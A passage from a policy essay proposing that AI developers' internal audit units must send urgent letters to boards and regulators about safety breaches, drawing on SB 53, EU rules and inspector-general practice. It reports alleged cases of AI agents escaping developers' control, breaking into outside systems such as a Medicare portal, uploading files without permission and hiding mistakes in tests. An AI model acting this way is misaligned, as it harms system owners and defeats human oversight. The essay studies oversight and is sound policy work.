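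The public will learn little from the reports that developers file in California. SB 53 exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents, but only with anonymous, combined information. Although developers have good reasons to keep security details secret, readers will not be able to tell which company had a problem.

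### Who decides what to report

California's, New York's and the EU's incident rules require the company to report. The law sets the threshold, but the company's managers decide whether an incident meets it, much as Maguire relied on government lawyers to decide whether he had to forward a complaint. None of these rules requires a company's internal auditors to write to the regulator if managers decide that an incident doesn't meet the threshold.

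Regulators can punish managers who decide wrongly. A violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million, and the EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both penalties are stronger than any Congress attached to the seven-day letter, but they work only if the regulator finds out about the incident some other way.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and accused it of testing dangerous technology without proper safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 of them public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that relays NBC News, gives both figures. If they are right, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed roughly two-thirds of the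 incidents.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and many of the incidents may have been trivial. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had acted thoroughly and transparently and that the suit singled it out for a problem all the major laboratories have, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report that cites AFP. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, which supports his point about the other laboratories and is a reason to want reports from all of them. At the October inquiry, Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. An independent auditor could check that claim.

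Most exceptions to management's control are for individuals. SB 53 protects certain employees who go directly to California's attorney general or a federal authority. They must work on assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An internal auditor who does this work could qualify. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

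Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and must share those concerns with officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who worried in August about the Medicare breach could have used this channel to inform OpenAI's board, if the concern met the same test, but the board might not have heard until November.

The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Both routes let people outside management report problems, but neither requires them to. An employee who notices a problem must decide whether it is serious enough to risk their career, while an auditor under Section 10A can cite a legal duty to report it.

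### Voluntary promises

OpenAI published its own reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, six days after it emailed Services Australia. With the framework, it released six reports on models that had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. The Medicare breach cannot have been among them, because it became public only when Albanese announced it eight days later.

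Any employee can flag an incident under OpenAI's framework. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* adds that a third, slower track has no fixed timetable and covers complex cases and those where OpenAI may need to notify someone outside the company.

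This gets the priorities backward. A model that hides a mistake in a test may interest researchers, but a model that breaks into a government website has created a problem for someone who doesn't yet know about it. The framework deals with publication, and waiting to publish a security hole until its owner has fixed it is sensible, but OpenAI could still set a short deadline for telling the owner privately. Kwon has since promised that the company will notify affected organizations immediately, even if it doesn't fully understand what happened.

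That promise would have prevented most of the 29-day delay, but management can change it. One of the six reports described a model that had uploaded a file to the internet without permission in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI told the public. The company also discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported on it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said then that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. Nolan (2026) concluded in Fortune's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That fairly describes the formal reporting rules for a breach like this one, though it is a little too strong given the leaks, the lawsuit and Albanese's announcement.

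Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If that legislation copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, it would not have covered the Medicare portal breach that prompted it.

The White House has relied on a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. These measures resemble inspectors general's semiannual reports more than their seven-day letters. They could help a board learn about incidents that now stay with the security team, and managers would find an external auditor harder to ignore than two worried employees. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so it would give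 the auditor no legal power to overrule managers who decided to keep an incident from the government.

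## What an urgent letter from an AI developer's audit unit would need

No law on AI incidents required anyone at OpenAI to report the Medicare breach to someone above the managers. Legislators could create that duty by requiring a developer's internal audit unit to send an urgent letter like an inspector general's.

An internal audit unit is a team inside a company that checks whether managers are controlling risks properly. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors and not to the managers whose work the unit checks. Unlike inspectors general, internal auditors normally report to nobody outside the company.

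### What developers have now

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found no sign of such a unit at any frontier AI developer. He relied on public information from 2024 or earlier, and noted that a company might have a unit it hasn't disclosed or calls something else. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Meta and Google's parent company presumably have units that check their finances and computer systems.

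But those units may not check AI safety. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that anyone independently checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Outside evaluators mostly test particular models for particular dangers and rarely look at how a company uses a model internally before release.

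Some developers have teams that do part of an audit unit's job. Schuett mentions an Anthropic team assigned to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. OpenAI has announced a Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council. But he found no team responsible for telling the board whether the company's risk management works.

When Schuett reviewed the policies, OpenAI's directors could overrule senior managers on certain safety decisions, and Anthropic's had to approve changes to its safety policy. But directors who don't work at the company full time depend on executives for information, and they can't act on a breach they haven't heard about.

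The European Union's code of practice partly addresses this problem. A company that signs the code must make someone responsible for checking how well the company manages systemic risks and for reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company can give the work to an internal audit unit, an outside firm or another team.

### Where the auditors' own rules stop

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which writes the professional standards for internal auditors, has a rule for cases where managers accept too much risk. Under the 2017 version, *Standard 2600*, a chief audit executive who concludes that managers have accepted a risk that may be unacceptable to the organization must discuss it with senior management, and must tell the board if that doesn't resolve the matter. Standard 11.5 of the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards now covers the subject.

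The procedure ends there. The chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk, and has met the rule's requirements even if the directors hear the warning and decide to accept the risk. The rule sets no deadline and names no one outside the company to notify.

The rule also concerns risks that are unacceptable *to the organization*. That standard works reasonably well for fraud, since the company would lose its own money. But an AI developer might accept a risk that mostly threatens other people, such as the owners of websites that its agents could attack.

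A law could add a regulator as a further recipient without changing the two existing steps. The IIA's *Two Way Mapping* of its old and new standards already says that features of an industry or jurisdiction sometimes justify departing from a requirement, provided the auditor still achieves the requirement's purpose and documents the reasons.

### Who should raise the alarm

Internal auditors are at the company every day, so they can read test results, sit in on safety meetings and interview staff without the company having to send its secrets to outsiders. Schuett argues that they could catch a developer that follows its safety framework only superficially. Pausing a model is expensive, so the people who would have to order a pause have a strong incentive to decide that the existing safeguards are good enough.

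Schuett also wants internal auditors to receive reports from worried employees. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the case to the board, which would deal with management. They could also advise the engineer about other options, but Schuett does not propose that the auditors themselves write to a regulator.

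Studies of other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That is only modest support for Schuett's argument, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He also warns that senior managers can gain influence over an audit unit and that few people know both auditing and AI.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider a company's own unit too dependent to provide credible assurance. They want outside auditors to have deep access to private information, including information about models that a company uses only internally. The board and relevant executives would get the full report, and regulators would get it "in some cases". The public would see a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair.

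Brundage and colleagues are right that employees cannot convincingly vouch for their own employer. But an urgent letter contains bad news, and a regulator has less reason to suspect employees of exaggerating their company's failures than of hiding them. The bigger danger is that employees won't write the letter at all. Outside auditors are also tempted to stay silent when the client pays them, as BDO's conduct over the missing $2.3 million suggests. Brundage and colleagues recognize this and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

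An outside firm may also be absent when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with continuous automated monitoring. That would help, but someone must still notice an incident before it can prompt a review.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would adopt the idea on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

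These embedded evaluators could see a problem as early as an employee would, but would work for someone else. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to cover them too. For now, a developer that dislikes its evaluators' findings can end a voluntary arrangement, much as it could dismiss an employee.

It also matters who hears from the evaluators. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, examine models during training and report incidents, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The article doesn't say who would receive the incident reports. If only managers received them, the evaluators would be no better placed than OpenAI's security team was in August.

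Whistleblower law lets individuals bypass these people. Under California's SB 53, certain employees can go to the attorney general even if the auditors are timid and the board doesn't care, but many will understandably keep quiet to protect their careers.

A developer could use all four approaches. The duty to write an urgent letter suits the internal audit unit best, because the unit is always present and checking on managers is already its job. Embedded evaluators should have the right to send the same kind of letter, so that a weak audit unit cannot block a warning. Outside auditors could later check whether the unit had sent the letters it should have, and whistleblowers would still be protected if the other three failed to report a problem.

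### What should trigger a letter

Congress left the trigger for a seven-day letter too vague, and California made its definition of a critical safety incident too narrow. An audit unit would do better with a short list of events that it can check. It should have to write when it has reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the company has used or released a model without a safeguard that the law or its own safety framework requires
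- one of the company's AI systems has broken into someone else's computers or escaped the company's control
- someone has refused the unit information it needs to investigate either of these, or has not supplied it within ten days.

The "reasonable grounds" standard would stop the unit from waiting to establish every fact before writing, as Brian Miller did over the Las Vegas conference. The ten-day limit covers long delays in which no one openly refuses, as in the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. A manager's promise to fix the problem should not cancel the letter.

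A company could try to avoid letters by weakening its safety framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says its "frontier compliance framework", a supplement to its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal use of models (relayed by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If Calvin is right, an auditor could not report a breach of that framework when Anthropic used a model only internally. Legislators could require some minimum safeguards. The audit unit should also have to report any change to a framework that would excuse a breach the unit had already found.

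Managers may become less open with an auditor who can write to the state. Schuett expects some resistance even when auditors lack that power, because executives may fear that auditors will find flaws in their work, especially if the executives can be held personally liable. A short list of triggers should help, since managers could still discuss weak tests and near misses without prompting a letter.

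The unit should also be able to read the company's records directly. Gomez and colleagues list logs, monitoring systems and computer code among the sources auditors might use, though wider access increases the risk of a leak. Auditors who can see which models are running, and with what safeguards, depend less on what managers choose to tell them. Some managers would still hide serious breaches, but they already have reasons to do so.

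### Sending and forwarding the letter

The chief audit executive should send the letter within three days after anyone in the unit has reasonable grounds to believe that one of the listed events has occurred. The deadline would then not depend on when the executive found out, which would avoid a dispute like the one over when Joseph Cuffari learned of the erased Secret Service messages. If the executive misses the deadline, a deputy should be required to send the letter.

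The letter could go straight to a regulator, as urgent reports from the first HEW inspector general went straight to Congress. But sending it through the chief executive means that a senior person has to read it, the company can correct mistakes, and the regulator gets both sides at once. The chief executive may be at fault, as the chairman of the Chemical Safety Board was, so the board of directors should receive a copy the same day.

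The chief executive should then have seven calendar days from receiving the letter to forward it. Section 10A's deadline of one business day suits a company whose auditor has usually raised the problem with management already. An AI developer's chief executive might be hearing of the problem for the first time and would need a few days to check the facts.

If the finding involves a security hole in someone else's system, the company should tell the owner immediately, without waiting for the letter. The letter also should not extend any shorter deadline the company has under another law.

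### A company has no Congress

Seven-day letters go to members of Congress who control the agency's budget and can summon its head to a hearing. A company has a board of directors instead. Unlike a congressional committee, the board can replace the chief executive, but using that power can be difficult. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. After an outcry inside and outside the company, he returned and some of the directors had to resign.

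Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither manages Anthropic, so they would be natural recipients for a letter. An independent trust will control a majority of the board's seats, but the company's seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

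The letter should go to both the board and a regulator. Directors have a duty to the company, which may suffer if the news gets out, so a regulator is needed to represent the people outside the company who bear the risk.

California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office already receive incident reports from developers, so either could also receive an audit unit's urgent letters. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for an agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft. If Congress created such an agency, the letters should go there instead, because it would have more power to act on them.

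A regulator can also act, whereas a congressional committee can only apply pressure. But the law should require the regulator to acknowledge each letter and decide within a fixed period whether to investigate. Otherwise a letter could sit unread in an inbox, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

### Comments and the eighth day

The chief executive should be able to attach comments of any length but not edit the letter or replace it with a summary, which Section 10A allows companies to do. Brundage and colleagues suggest handling disagreements fairly by letting the company correct factual errors and record its objections, so that readers can see how the auditor answered them.

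The chief audit executive should add any valid correction to the letter but should not be able to withdraw it. Otherwise the company could spend the seven days pressing the executive to withdraw it, as the EPA pressed Charles Sheehan.

If the chief audit executive has no proof by the end of the seventh day that the regulator has the letter, the bypass should apply, and the executive must send the whole letter directly on the eighth day. As under Section 10A, the auditor would not have to declare an impasse first. The regulator would also learn what the problem was, which Congress did not learn from Michael Atkinson's 2019 notice.

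The company's lawyers could still argue that the finding did not qualify for a letter, but they would have to do so in the comments, and the regulator would judge the argument. Joseph Maguire withheld the Ukraine complaint on such grounds, but the chief executive could not withhold the letter that way.

### Protecting the auditor

Only the board should be able to dismiss the chief audit executive, and it should have to give the regulator written reasons 30 days beforehand. A similar notice rule did not stop the mass firings of inspectors general in January 2025. The rule should therefore also require the deputy to send any unsent letter if the company dismisses or suspends the chief audit executive, who should still be able to brief the regulator.

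Money may deter an auditor from reporting as much as the fear of dismissal does. The Standard puts Anthropic's expected value after its stock-market listing at $1.5 trillion. An auditor with shares in such a company could lose a lot of money by reporting a serious breach just before the listing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead outside auditor hold no direct stake in the company. An AI developer should likewise pay its chief audit executive in cash, appoint them for a fixed term, and offer no bonus tied to the share price or to releasing a model on time.

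### Secrets and legal privilege

A letter about a missing safeguard could help an attacker if it leaked. The letter should therefore be short and say which safeguard was missing, for how long, on what kind of model, and whether the company has restored it. Sheehan took the same approach to his unfinished investigation.

The technical evidence could stay at the company, where the regulator's staff could inspect it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to a few members of an audit team on-site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The leaders of Congress read the complaint about Gabbard without keeping copies, but arranging that took months. A developer should therefore agree on the procedure with the regulator before anyone needs it.

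Legal privilege is a harder problem, because a company could have its lawyers run an investigation and then refuse to share the results. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. The audit unit should collect its own evidence and leave legal advice out of the letter. Legislators should specify that sending the letter does not waive privilege toward anyone else. Such a waiver was the Chemical Safety Board chairman's main worry. Legislators should also override confidentiality agreements and protect auditors who write in good faith from lawsuits. A company could promise some of these protections voluntarily, but it could later withdraw them.

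### From day 0 to day 8

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires an automated monitor to watch everything a new model does on the company's own systems. An auditor compares the framework with the company's logs and finds that engineers have used the model for 12 days with the monitor switched off. The chief audit executive writes to the chief executive that day, a Monday.

| Day | If the chief executive forwards the letter | If the chief executive refuses |
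|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | The chief executive and the board receive the letter | The chief executive and the board receive the letter |
| 1, Tuesday | Engineers switch the monitor on and start checking what the model did without it | Engineers switch the monitor on, and the chief executive calls the matter closed |
| 3, Thursday | Managers show that the monitor was off for nine days, not 12, and the auditor adds a correction | The company's top lawyer argues that the framework doesn't cover internal testing |
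| 7, Monday | The chief executive sends the regulator the letter, the correction and comments, with a copy to the auditor | The chief executive sends nothing |
| 8, Tuesday | The auditor has the copy and needs to do nothing more | The auditor sends the regulator the letter and the lawyer's argument |

Either way, the monitor is working again by Tuesday, so the chief executive might reasonably ask why a regulator needs to know. One reason is that nobody yet knows what the model did while the monitor was off. The regulator could ask the company to go back through its records, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach, and could check whether other developers have had similar failures.

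Refusing gains the chief executive one day and gives the regulator a reason to wonder what else the company is hiding. The lawyer's argument may be correct, and if it is, the regulator can close the case. A chief executive who believes the argument would do better to put it in the comments.

Under the auditors' professional rule, by contrast, the chief audit executive would raise the missing monitor with senior management, who would switch it on. If that settled the matter, the rule would not require the auditor to tell the board or anyone outside the company.

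The alternatives might also work, but less reliably. An embedded evaluator could notice the missing monitor on the first day, before any auditor did. An outside auditor might find it months later, unless the company had continuous monitoring. An engineer could go to California's attorney general, but a monitor that someone forgot to switch on might not meet SB 53's test.

The letter can speed up a warning only after someone inside the company has found the problem. None of the deadlines would help if the auditor never looked at the logs, or if an engineer had kept the model's activity out of them.

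### If no letter ever arrives

Auditors might never use the letter. At the rate GAO's surveys found for seven-day letters, the audit units of the six companies that signed the White House accord would together send one about every 109 years.

AI developers would likely need to send letters more often than that, since some of the incidents alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably have met the second trigger on the list. If the companies sent no letters for several years, the most likely explanation would be that the auditors were missing problems or keeping quiet about them.

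To find out which, the regulator could require each chief audit executive to sign a statement every three months. The statement would list the number of letters sent, the cases in which the unit considered a letter but decided against one, and any times the unit was refused information. An auditor can easily put off a difficult letter, but would find it harder to sign a false statement that there was nothing to report.

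The regulator should publish the number of letters from each developer every year, after a delay long enough to protect open investigations. The SEC's secrecy about Section 10A reports has made it hard for outsiders to judge whether that rule works. Outside auditors could also sample a developer's known incidents and check whether each one led to a letter. If the developer had logged 20 break-ins and its own auditors had sent no letters, the regulator could ask why.
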